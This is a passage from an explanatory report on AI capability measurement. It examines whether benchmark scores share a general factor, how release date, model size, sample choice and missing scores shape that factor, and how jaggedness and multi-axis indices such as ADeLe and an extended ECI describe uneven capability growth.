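The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but predicted new answers badly, which suggests it was partly fitting noise. Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain bifactor structure, which adds six specific abilities to the general one. It had the best accuracy and beat every simpler structure in all the repetitions, but its accuracy was only slightly higher than the single factor's, at 0.91 against 0.87.

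None of the six structures reached the usual standard of fit, and all of them underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. Some of the flexible structures also fitted well after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks, so the benchmark labels explain only part of what the questions share beyond general ability. They add that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether this happens with language models.

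### A vector of slopes

Hardy and colleagues then asked how each ability changes with a model's size. They estimated a slope, β, for each ability: the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in parameters. They summarised how dependable each slope is by

reliability = β²/(β² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the slope across the repeated analyses. The general factor's slope was 1.05, with a reliability of 0.97. The specific factor for MMLU-Pro had a slope of 0.52 and a reliability of 0.57. The other five slopes lay between −0.08 and 0.13, with reliabilities from 0.05 for BBH to 0.39 for IFEval.

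These low reliabilities mostly reflect slopes close to zero. The reliability formula implies that the slope for GPQA's specific factor varied by about 0.14 between analyses, less than the general factor's 0.18. Larger models therefore do better on GPQA because they are better in general, with hardly any additional gain specific to science questions. On MMLU-Pro, larger models also have extra knowledge that adds to the general gain.

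Instruction tuning was associated with a gain of 1.82 on the specific factor for IFEval, a loss of 1.03 on the specific factor for MuSR, and slightly lower general ability. The MuSR estimate was much less reliable than the IFEval estimate. Different people built these models in different ways, so the associations don't prove that instruction tuning caused the differences.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that scaling is "a vector of slopes", meaning a set of separate rates. When they fitted a single slope to the ordinary benchmark scores, its reliability was only 0.53, because the effect of model size differed so much between benchmarks, model types and contributors. Progress over time is not the same as an increase in size, but it could also have one rate for general ability and others for specific abilities that developers improve through particular kinds of training. A composite index would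 then mainly reflect the general rate, mixed with some of the others.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, and this order correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 models in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Models at the very top tend to have close scores, so a specific strength or a little noise is enough to reorder them. This matters for a growth rate because the frontier is whichever model is on top at each date.

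### How one factor and several factors can both be right

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 open base models | 8 benchmarks | Component analysis | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Bifactor model | General factor 66%, plus one group factor |
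| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | ECI benchmarks from 2023 on | Component analysis | First component about half, second borderline |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models | 12 benchmarks | Component analysis | First component 79% |
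| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 open models | 6 benchmarks, by question | Six structures compared | General factor plus specific factors |

Some of the disagreement is only about description. Suppose a battery has two mathematics tests and two coding tests, each with a loading of 0.8 on a general factor. A second, uncorrelated factor contrasts the two subjects, with loadings of 0.4 for the mathematics tests and −0.4 for the coding tests. When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Tests of the same subject therefore correlate at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and tests of different subjects at 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. The general factor explains 64% of the variance and the contrast explains 16%.

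A researcher can rotate these two factors by 45 degrees without changing any correlation between the tests. The mathematics tests then load at 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on the other, and the coding tests do the reverse. The factors now look like a mathematical skill and a coding skill, each explaining 40% of the variance, rather than one dominant ability and a lesser factor. Both versions explain 80% in total and fit the data equally well. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that their loadings are fixed only up to such a rotation, so their eight skills are compatible with a strong general factor.

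The remaining disagreement arises because some studies measure how large the leading dimension is, while others test whether any systematic pattern remains after accounting for it. One dimension can dominate even when a single-factor model fits badly, as in Ilić and Gignac's data. With thousands of AI models, even a weak remaining pattern is detectable.

### How much one number predicts

The first premise holds only if one number per model can predict most of that model's scores. In the studies that report a figure, the leading dimension explains between about half and four-fifths of the variance in scores.

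Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the part of a score general capability doesn't explain is independent across models. If two models are one standard deviation apart in general capability, the stronger one has a 76% chance of scoring higher on a typical benchmark when general capability explains half the variance in scores, and a 92% chance when it explains four-fifths. With a gap of two standard deviations, the chances are 92% and over 99%. With a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, they are only 56% and 61%.

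The premise therefore holds well enough for models that are far apart, such as the best of 2024 and the best of 2026, on tasks like those in the benchmarks. It is much weaker for two frontier models released in the same month. A growth rate measured over two years depends mostly on large differences between models, so the specific factors undermine it less than they undermine a ranking of the leaders. The single dimension still looks more dominant in some data than in others, and Ruan and colleagues warn that such an analysis "depends heavily on the set of models and benchmarks chosen".

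## How the choice of benchmarks and models shapes the general factor

The leading dimension explains half the variance in one collection of scores and four-fifths in another, partly because the collections cover different periods. Models released years apart differ on almost every benchmark, so steady progress can produce a general factor even among unrelated abilities.

### A trend that looks like a factor

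Suppose that a model's score on benchmark j is

zⱼ = T + uⱼ

T is a level shared by all benchmarks and all models of a given year, and it rises once a year. The rest of the score, uⱼ, is unrelated to the corresponding part of the score on any other benchmark. Among models of the same year, those that do well in mathematics are therefore no better than the others at coding.

Two benchmarks have only T in common. If T varies four times as much as u across the whole sample, their correlation is

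r = Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(u)) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

Within a single year T is constant, so the correlation is zero. For five such benchmarks, the share formula (1 + (K − 1)r)/K shows that the first component explains 84% of the variance over all years and 20%, the minimum, within a year. A researcher who pooled the years would find a very strong general factor in data that contain no general ability.

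Real progress is more gradual, so the result depends on the length of the period the sample covers. If releases are spread evenly over W years and the trend rises by b a year, the variance of T is b²W²/12. The table is based on a trend that rises by 1.73 standard deviations of u a year, which makes the variance of T four times that of u over four years.

| Period covered | Correlation | First component of five benchmarks |
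|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.80 | 84% |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 60% |
| 1 year | 0.20 | 36% |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 25% |

Real scores usually combine a trend with some correlation among models of the same date. If release date accounts for a share s of the variance in each benchmark, and the scores of same-date models correlate at r₀, the correlation in the whole sample is

r = s + (1 − s)r₀

The claim that benchmark scores have risen together requires only a correlation across years, which any set of benchmarks will show if models keep improving on all of them. The claim that one general ability has grown also requires r₀, the correlation between benchmark scores among models released at the same time, to be well above zero. Otherwise, once we know a model's release date, its score on one benchmark doesn't help us predict its score on another, and the growth rate is only an average of separate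 trends.

### Removing the trend from real scores

Epoch AI supports its single scale with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks rather than their scores. The median correlation is 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

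These figures mix the two kinds of correlation, as Epoch AI warns. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. In its newsletter, Epoch AI adds that long time spans help explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ. Some samples are also tiny, since a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about one time in nine.

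Krakauer removed the trend directly. The full dataset covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

For each benchmark, Krakauer then fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. In the remaining variation, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77%. In a version with four benchmarks and 22 models, the first component's share fell from 93% to 81%. The formula above fits these results well. With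 s at about 0.6 and r₀ at 0.71, it gives a correlation of 0.88 in the whole sample, which matches the correlation implied by a first component of 90%. Much of the factor therefore remains after adjusting for release date, and r₀ is far from zero in these data.

*One Capability or Many?* repeated the analysis on newer models, using 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) from Artificial Analysis' July 2026 leaderboard. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one.

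Neither adjustment isolates how much of the common rise in scores came from growth in a single ability. Later models have better training data and methods, so the part of the scores that rises with release date includes real progress. If a general ability exists and has grown steadily, removing the trend removes that growth, along with any correlation that arises only because separate abilities improved over the same period. The adjusted share measures how much of the remaining variation between models lies along one dimension.

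### The rise and fall of the factor

Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. The chance level in the table is the share that 5% of shuffled datasets exceed.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | Too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
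| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | Too few models |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor peaked while developers were all building larger models and training them on more data, then weakened as they began to specialise. The last row can't support this because four models are too few for a parallel analysis, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even with seven models, random data exceed 64% one time in twenty.

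The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but range restriction could explain it more simply. Correlations shrink when a sample covers only a narrow band of ability. Suppose general capability accounts for 90% of the variance in each benchmark, which makes the benchmarks correlate at 0.90. If the spread of general capability then halves, its variance falls to a quarter, and the correlation becomes 0.225/(0.225 + 0.1), or 0.69. The actual average correlation fell to 0.73, so the whole decline could have come from models being closer together in overall strength, without any specialisation. Pooling all the periods gives 93%, higher than any single period, as one would expect if the trend adds to the correlations.

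Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and measured how far each addition turned the factor's direction, meaning the relative weights of the benchmarks in it. With four benchmarks, the direction never turned by more than 0.57 degrees in one step. With GPQA Diamond included, it turned by 6.4 degrees when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was added. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation" and links it to models' growing use of tools such as code interpreters.

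One model is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the full sample, leaving out DeepSeek V3 turns the weights by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees when any single model is left out. The turn also makes little practical difference, since two general scores calculated with weights 6.4 degrees apart would correlate at over 0.99 in these data. Still, the finding shows that a factor can look perfectly stable on one battery and less stable once a single benchmark is added.

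Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor, for example knowledge against programming. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but the subtraction itself produces this pattern. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. If those remaining scores vary equally across benchmarks, their average correlation must be −1/(K − 1) for K benchmarks, or −0.25 for five. The trend-adjusted scores are better evidence about the weaker factors. In those, GSM8K correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval but only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond, so some benchmarks are more closely related than others, but no pair is negatively correlated.

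### Narrow samples and saturated benchmarks

Range restriction can also lower a single benchmark's correlation with general capability. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of how fast AI services become cheaper for a given quality, accuracy on a set of chess puzzles correlated at only 0.21 with estimated general capability across 20 models. These models covered a narrow range of ability, so the low correlation doesn't show that chess has little to do with general capability.

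Correlations also weaken when a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. The remaining differences between them are small, and random error makes up more of them. If half the variance in such scores is noise, even a perfect measure of the same ability can't correlate with them at more than √0.5, or 0.71. *The Price of Intelligence* found that every benchmark it examined was least informative about the models at the top of its range. Only one pair of the benchmarks it compared ranked their shared models in roughly opposite orders. Both were mathematics tests, GSM8K and a recent one, with 11 models in common. Saturation of GSM8K is a likely reason, since strong models now get nearly all of it right.

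A saturated benchmark can still correlate strongly with other benchmarks in a sample that covers many years, because the low scores of old models keep the correlations high. This complicates estimating a growth rate, because the benchmark makes capability look one-dimensional over the whole period but adds almost nothing to the measurement of the newest models.

Some correlations between benchmarks remain high in narrower samples of models. *BenchScope* (2026) compared BBH and MMLU-Pro, two of the benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, in seven groups of models divided by size, family and openness. The two benchmarks ranked models similarly in every group, with rank correlations ranging from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 within the Qwen family.

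### Copies among the models and among the benchmarks

Many entries on open leaderboards are versions of the same base model, further trained or merged with other models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) tested how well the scores of related models predict a model's own scores. For specialised knowledge and complex reasoning, averaging the related models' scores worked better than a more elaborate method, because models tend to inherit these abilities. Averaging worked badly for instruction following, with a correlation of only 0.175 between predicted and actual scores, because further training changes that ability a great deal.

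Models that inherit their scores from a base model are not independent observations. In the extreme case, a hundred exact copies of seven base models add no information to the original seven. With only seven models and four benchmarks, the first component can explain 64% of the variance by chance. A parallel analysis based on a hundred independent models would have a far lower threshold, so a general factor would pass too easily.

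Including several configurations of the same model makes a result look more certain than it is, but it doesn't necessarily make the general factor look larger. When *One Capability or Many?* reran its analysis with only one configuration of each model, the leading factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, although the sample shrank only from 96 rows to 89. The effect of removing the date trend also grew, from 15 points to 24. The leading factor's share is not a precise measurement, since removing so few rows changed it this much.

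Near-duplicate benchmarks can produce a dominant but narrow factor. If four programming tests correlate with each other at 0.9, and a fifth test, of history, correlates with none of them, the first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.9)/5, or 74%, of the variance but measures only programming. The 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* include two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which a model uses tools to serve a customer. Such pairs give some kinds of work extra influence on what the factor measures.

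The number of dimensions found also depends on how finely researchers divide the tests. *BenchScope* estimates that the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard provide only 1.7 independent signals. Splitting them into 43 subtasks, in a smaller sample of 188 models, gave an estimate of 4.5, which is few for 43 scores but too many for a single dimension to capture.

### Missing scores

No large collection has a score for every model on every benchmark, so researchers must either fill the gaps or drop models and benchmarks with missing scores. Filling the gaps, as Epoch AI did for its component analysis, can create the correlations they want to study. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated, and half the models lack a score on the second. Filling each gap with the model's standing on the first benchmark raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. Real methods are less crude, but they can also inflate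 correlations.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores were available. They filled in the rest with a method that allows for two dimensions, and every benchmark then had a positive weight on the first. In the published scores alone, two of the 133 benchmarks did not correlate positively with that dimension, so the filled-in table looked slightly more uniform than the published data.

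Dropping incomplete data has a different cost. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also picked out blocks of models that had taken all of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | Models with all the scores | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90% |
| 7 | 11 | 78% |
| 10 | 7 | 87% |
| 13 | 6 | 90% |

The share ranges from 78% to 90% across the four blocks, even though all four come from the same table of scores. Adding benchmarks also leaves far fewer models with complete scores. *One Capability or Many?* had the same trade-off and did not fill in missing scores, which cut its sample from 421 configurations to 96. Those 96 are mostly systems prominent enough for someone to have run every test on them.

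### How benchmarks are selected

A benchmark is more useful to developers and researchers when current models get different scores on it. One way to build such a test is to collect a large pool of questions, give them to a panel of models and discard those that many of the models answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined how this filtering affects comparisons between models. Each panel model's answers affect which questions remain, and a wrong answer can keep a question in the test. If the benchmark's makers then score the model on the same answers, its effect on the selection can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

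Li also looked at MMLU-Pro, whose makers filtered questions from the older MMLU in this way. Descendants of Llama 2 held half of the panel's votes. The ranking of models on the remaining questions changed more than random selection or greater difficulty would explain, mainly among weak models close to guessing and among the Llama 2 descendants. Li did not establish any reversals among the panel's own models and unrelated systems. The filter may therefore matter little for strong models, but a benchmark's makers partly determine which models score differently on it.

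The same thing may happen to whole benchmarks. If small models beat large ones on a new test, its makers may well suspect an error, and other developers have little reason to report results on it. Popular benchmarks would then be largely those that reproduce the existing ranking of models, and the correlations between them would overstate how closely performance is related across all the tasks people care about.

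Analysts also drop benchmarks, usually for practical reasons. *One Capability or Many?* left out MMMU-Pro, its only candidate benchmark that uses images, because keeping it would have reduced the sample to at most 66. Image tasks were among those furthest from the general dimension in Epoch AI's component analysis, so leaving out MMMU-Pro probably made the factor look stronger. Dropping a single misfit can have a large effect. If five benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other and at only 0.2 with a sixth, the first component explains 71% of the variance in all six, but 84% once the sixth is dropped. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the misfit is IFEval, which tests how well models follow exact instructions. *BenchScope* found that removing it changed the estimated number of independent signals more than removing any other benchmark did.

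### When the factor stands in for model size

Model size, like release date, can raise all scores together, and a sample of open models may range from under one billion parameters to over a hundred billion. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, that published general factors are largely stand-ins for model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

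Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH, which include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor explained 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. Model size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, even though the analysis did not use size data. Kearns concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is also best explained as a proxy for scale.

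Kearns' remedy, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the equations explicitly. It has two layers:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The remainder term allows two models of the same size to differ in capability, and the error term allows for variation specific to each subtask. The transformation reverses the S-shaped relation between capability and score and accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. With this statistical model, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. They roughly correspond to simple parsing and counting, understanding of meaning, and multi-step reasoning.

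The dominant factor fell from 72% to 41% because transforming the scores split it, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores but without size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. *One Capability or Many?* based one of its thresholds on the reading that accounting for size caused the fall, and later called that reading mistaken. The split is also weak evidence against a general factor, since rotating the factors can produce such a split without changing the correlations.

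A simpler calculation in the thesis better shows how much size matters. Kearns removed the part of each subtask score that model size predicts, then correlated what was left. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Size accounts for a substantial part of the general factor in these data, but most of it remains among models of equal size.

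A factor that follows model size can still reflect ability. Older children are more able and do better on every test, so among children aged 6 to 16 a general factor would follow age closely. But it would exaggerate how much the tests have in common for children of the same age. Size and date play the same role for AI models. Kearns' remedy is sensible because it lets size influence capability without treating the two as the same thing. It also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), though chance could easily explain the difference.

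### What survives a change of sample

The positive correlations between benchmark scores are the most robust feature. They stay positive on average after controlling for release date or size, and they appear among old and new models, and among open and closed ones. A model's scores on other benchmarks also help predict its performance beyond what its release date does. In *One Capability or Many?*, a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in scores on a held-out benchmark of paid professional or agentic work, compared with 46% for release date and size together.

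The newest systems provide a stricter test because they were released close together. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used Epoch AI's public scores for 44 recent systems to predict which of two would do better on a given benchmark. Predictions based on the systems' results on other benchmarks were right for 83% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These systems were harder to order than older ones, as expected from range restriction, but their scores still had a good deal of structure in common.

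Some structure beyond the general factor also appears consistently, but its form varies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores most accurately with two dimensions, even for newer models they had left out when estimating the dimensions. Their second dimension separates long documents and coding from web search and competition mathematics. Krakauer's separates arithmetic and coding from harder mathematics and science, and Epoch AI's separates agentic tasks from vision. The second dimension evidently depends on which benchmarks and models are in the sample.

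The size of the leading dimension depends just as much on the sample. Its share rises when the sample covers a longer period or a wider range of ability, and falls when someone adds an unusual benchmark, so a figure such as 90% describes one collection of scores rather than AI models in general. A claim that general ability has grown should be judged by the figures for models of similar date. The share is 77% for Krakauer's mostly older models and about 60%, with a very wide margin of error, for the frontier models of 2026.

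## Jagged capability and growth rates that differ by domain

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, yet AI models also have a reputation for being uneven. A model may solve research-level mathematics but fail at something most people find easy, which writers on AI call jaggedness. Whether jaggedness rules out a single number for a model's capability, and therefore for its growth, depends on what the model is compared with.

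### Three comparisons

Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's abilities across tasks, judged against a stated reference. It needs a reference because different tests have no unit in common. If a model solves 95% of a maths exam and 75% of a set of visual puzzles, its maths may be stronger, or the exam may simply be easier. People use the word for three different comparisons:

- A model is jagged relative to people if it beats them on some tasks and loses on others, or beats them by very different margins.
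- A model is jagged relative to other models if its standing among them changes from task to task.
- Growth is jagged if models improve faster in one domain than in another, whatever level they started from.

One kind of unevenness can occur without the others. If every model were excellent at maths and poor at visual puzzles by the same margins, they would all be jagged compared with people but not with each other. If they then improved equally at both, their growth would be even too.

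Recent results include examples of the first two kinds. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved most of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A month later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, and reported that AI models seem to struggle to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering mean that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 170, and as well on software engineering benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 164. The six-point gap equals about five months of growth at the frontier, so the model is only mildly jagged by this standard.

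### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness relative to people. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, first choose a list of tasks. The list can cover cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the work for which people actually use AI. For each task they calculate

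z = (model's score − human average)/human standard deviation

and cut off any value beyond a limit such as ±3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation, and ΔJ is the change in J from one model generation to the next. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a J of 0, as does one that is equally bad at everything.

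The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which the human average is 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, on which the human average is 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
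| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini became both more capable and less jagged, since it gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics. The earlier model was clearly worse than the average person at these puzzles and its successor was better, which shows how quickly a weakness can disappear.

However, part of the difference in growth comes from the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks in mathematics that it could have gained at most another 0.51. A model that answered everything correctly would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and thus a J of 0.47, even though its answers would show no unevenness. Conversely, because of the cut-off, a model 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 30 above them on another would count as perfectly smooth. J is therefore hard to interpret for models far beyond human level,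 whose growth is often of most interest.

The result also depends on which people serve as the reference. AIME competitors are strong mathematics students, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary group. Morris and colleagues allow either average adults or experts as the baseline, and offer the two-test calculation only as an illustration. They call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", note that people are uneven too, and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern.

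### How a jagged model fits a general factor

Suppose that one factor explains 80% of the variance in every benchmark, which is near the top of the range found for AI models. A model's standardised score on a benchmark is then

z = √0.8 F + √0.2 u

where F is its general capability and u is a part specific to that benchmark, independent of everything else. Take two models that differ by half a standard deviation in F. On an average benchmark, the stronger model leads by √0.8 × 0.5, or 0.45. The difference between their specific parts has a standard deviation of √(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.63. The weaker model wins whenever that difference favours it by more than 0.45, which is 0.71 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this happens on 24% of benchmarks.

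The weaker model would outscore the stronger one on about nine of 39 benchmarks. It would typically lead by about 0.9 standard deviations on its best benchmark and trail by about 1.8 on its worst. A user who tried only those two tasks could reasonably call the models' capabilities jagged, even though a single factor explains four-fifths of the variation in the data.

Jaggedness relative to people doesn't reduce the factor at all if models share it. Imagine three models with these scores, in human standard deviations:

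| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Newest | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each model is about as jagged as Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Yet the two tests correlate perfectly across the models, and one factor explains 100% of the variance. Standardising the scores removes the profile the models share. Scores on both tests also rise by one standard deviation per generation, so a single rate describes their growth completely.

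### Predefined scales and the charge of inconsistency

Some researchers think the two findings can't both be right. Their alternative is ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), which scores models on predefined scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people believe. Each demand has a level from 0 (absent) to 5 or more. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

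A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand has a higher level, to stop other demands from interfering. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The calculation uses only that model's answers, so its profile stays the same when new models appear, whereas Epoch AI's scores for old models shift as new results are added.

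The scales still have a human reference. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that they based the levels on how many people it would take to have a better than 95% chance that at least one could answer. That number is ten at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, rising tenfold with each level.

Among the 15 models tested, scores on the knowledge scales mostly rose with model size. Reasoning at length before answering raised scores for logic and numbers and, more surprisingly, for understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that ability. Two models can therefore gain the same amount overall by improving at different abilities. All 15 models had come out by early 2025, so the results don't show how ability profiles have changed since.

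Zhou and colleagues also used the demand levels to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Scales used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands, plus how hard the answer is to guess | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
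| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Six scales did almost as well as the full set, especially on entirely new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues warn against discarding the rest, because the most useful scales differ between model families and would probably differ for other benchmarks.

In an essay promoting its method, the ADeLe Team says it is inconsistent to hold both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their capabilities are jagged. The team argues that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests, and that AI has neither advantage. If nearly all models of one generation have a capability, or nearly all lack it, it explains none of the differences between them and no factor will represent it. The team objects to the ECI for the same reasons, and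 because it has only one dimension.

The point about shared capabilities is correct, but it undermines the charge of inconsistency. A factor describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't reflect strengths or weaknesses that they all share. Models can therefore be very jagged relative to people and still differ from one another mainly along one dimension. Similarly, nearly everyone recognises faces easily and is bad at multiplying long numbers in their head, so people are extremely jagged relative to a pocket calculator. Intelligence test scores still show a strong general factor, because that contrast hardly varies from person to person.

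The objection does hold against anyone who equates the number of factors with the number of abilities. It also points to a real risk for growth rates. A skill that every model lacks doesn't affect the index until some models acquire it, and the index may then need a dimension that earlier data gave no reason to include.

### Four axes instead of one

Analyzing people and models together makes the profile that models share visible. People tend to do much better on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI than on GPQA's science questions, where most are close to guessing, while many models do the reverse. The ECI equation can't reproduce this pattern because it gives each person or model a single capability number, and the expected score on every test rises with that number. Whoever has the higher capability should therefore do better on both tests.

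An extension of the ECI from September 2026 deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is

score = g + (1 − g)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, and the four values of a are the benchmark's loadings, which set how much each ability counts. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one. The test-takers include nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four axes take their names from the benchmarks that depend most purely on them:

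| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models against people, end of August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2 and other abstract puzzles | Above average adults, level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, biology and chemistry questions | Above every tier | Already passed |
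| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, as nobody has run these tests on the newest models | None |

AI's lead over humans in science reflects broad recall more than research skill. Few human experts know several sciences in depth, and skilled generalists score 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

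A fit with four dimensions predicted held-out scores much better than a fit with one, by about 1,000 points on the measure used, with an uncertainty of 33. This is strong evidence that one dimension isn't enough to describe people and models together. It is weaker evidence that models alone need four, because the comparison included the human tiers and the puzzles that a one-dimensional fit can't account for.

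The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the method must estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. Two assumptions about order fixed this. One requires, for example, that experts be at least as good as generalists on every axis. Under the other, each release in a model family is expected to improve on the previous one, and by more if more time has passed. The second is reasonable, but it means some of the growth estimated for sparsely tested models comes from the assumption rather than their scores.

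Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models are still below the average adult in fluid intelligence and about to overtake every human tier on agentic tasks. The placement of the frontier models hardly differed between the two sets of runs, so the trends in AI are better established than the dates when models cross human levels. Those dates also depend on how far apart the human tiers are, so an earlier crossing doesn't by itself mean faster growth.

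### Growth rates side by side

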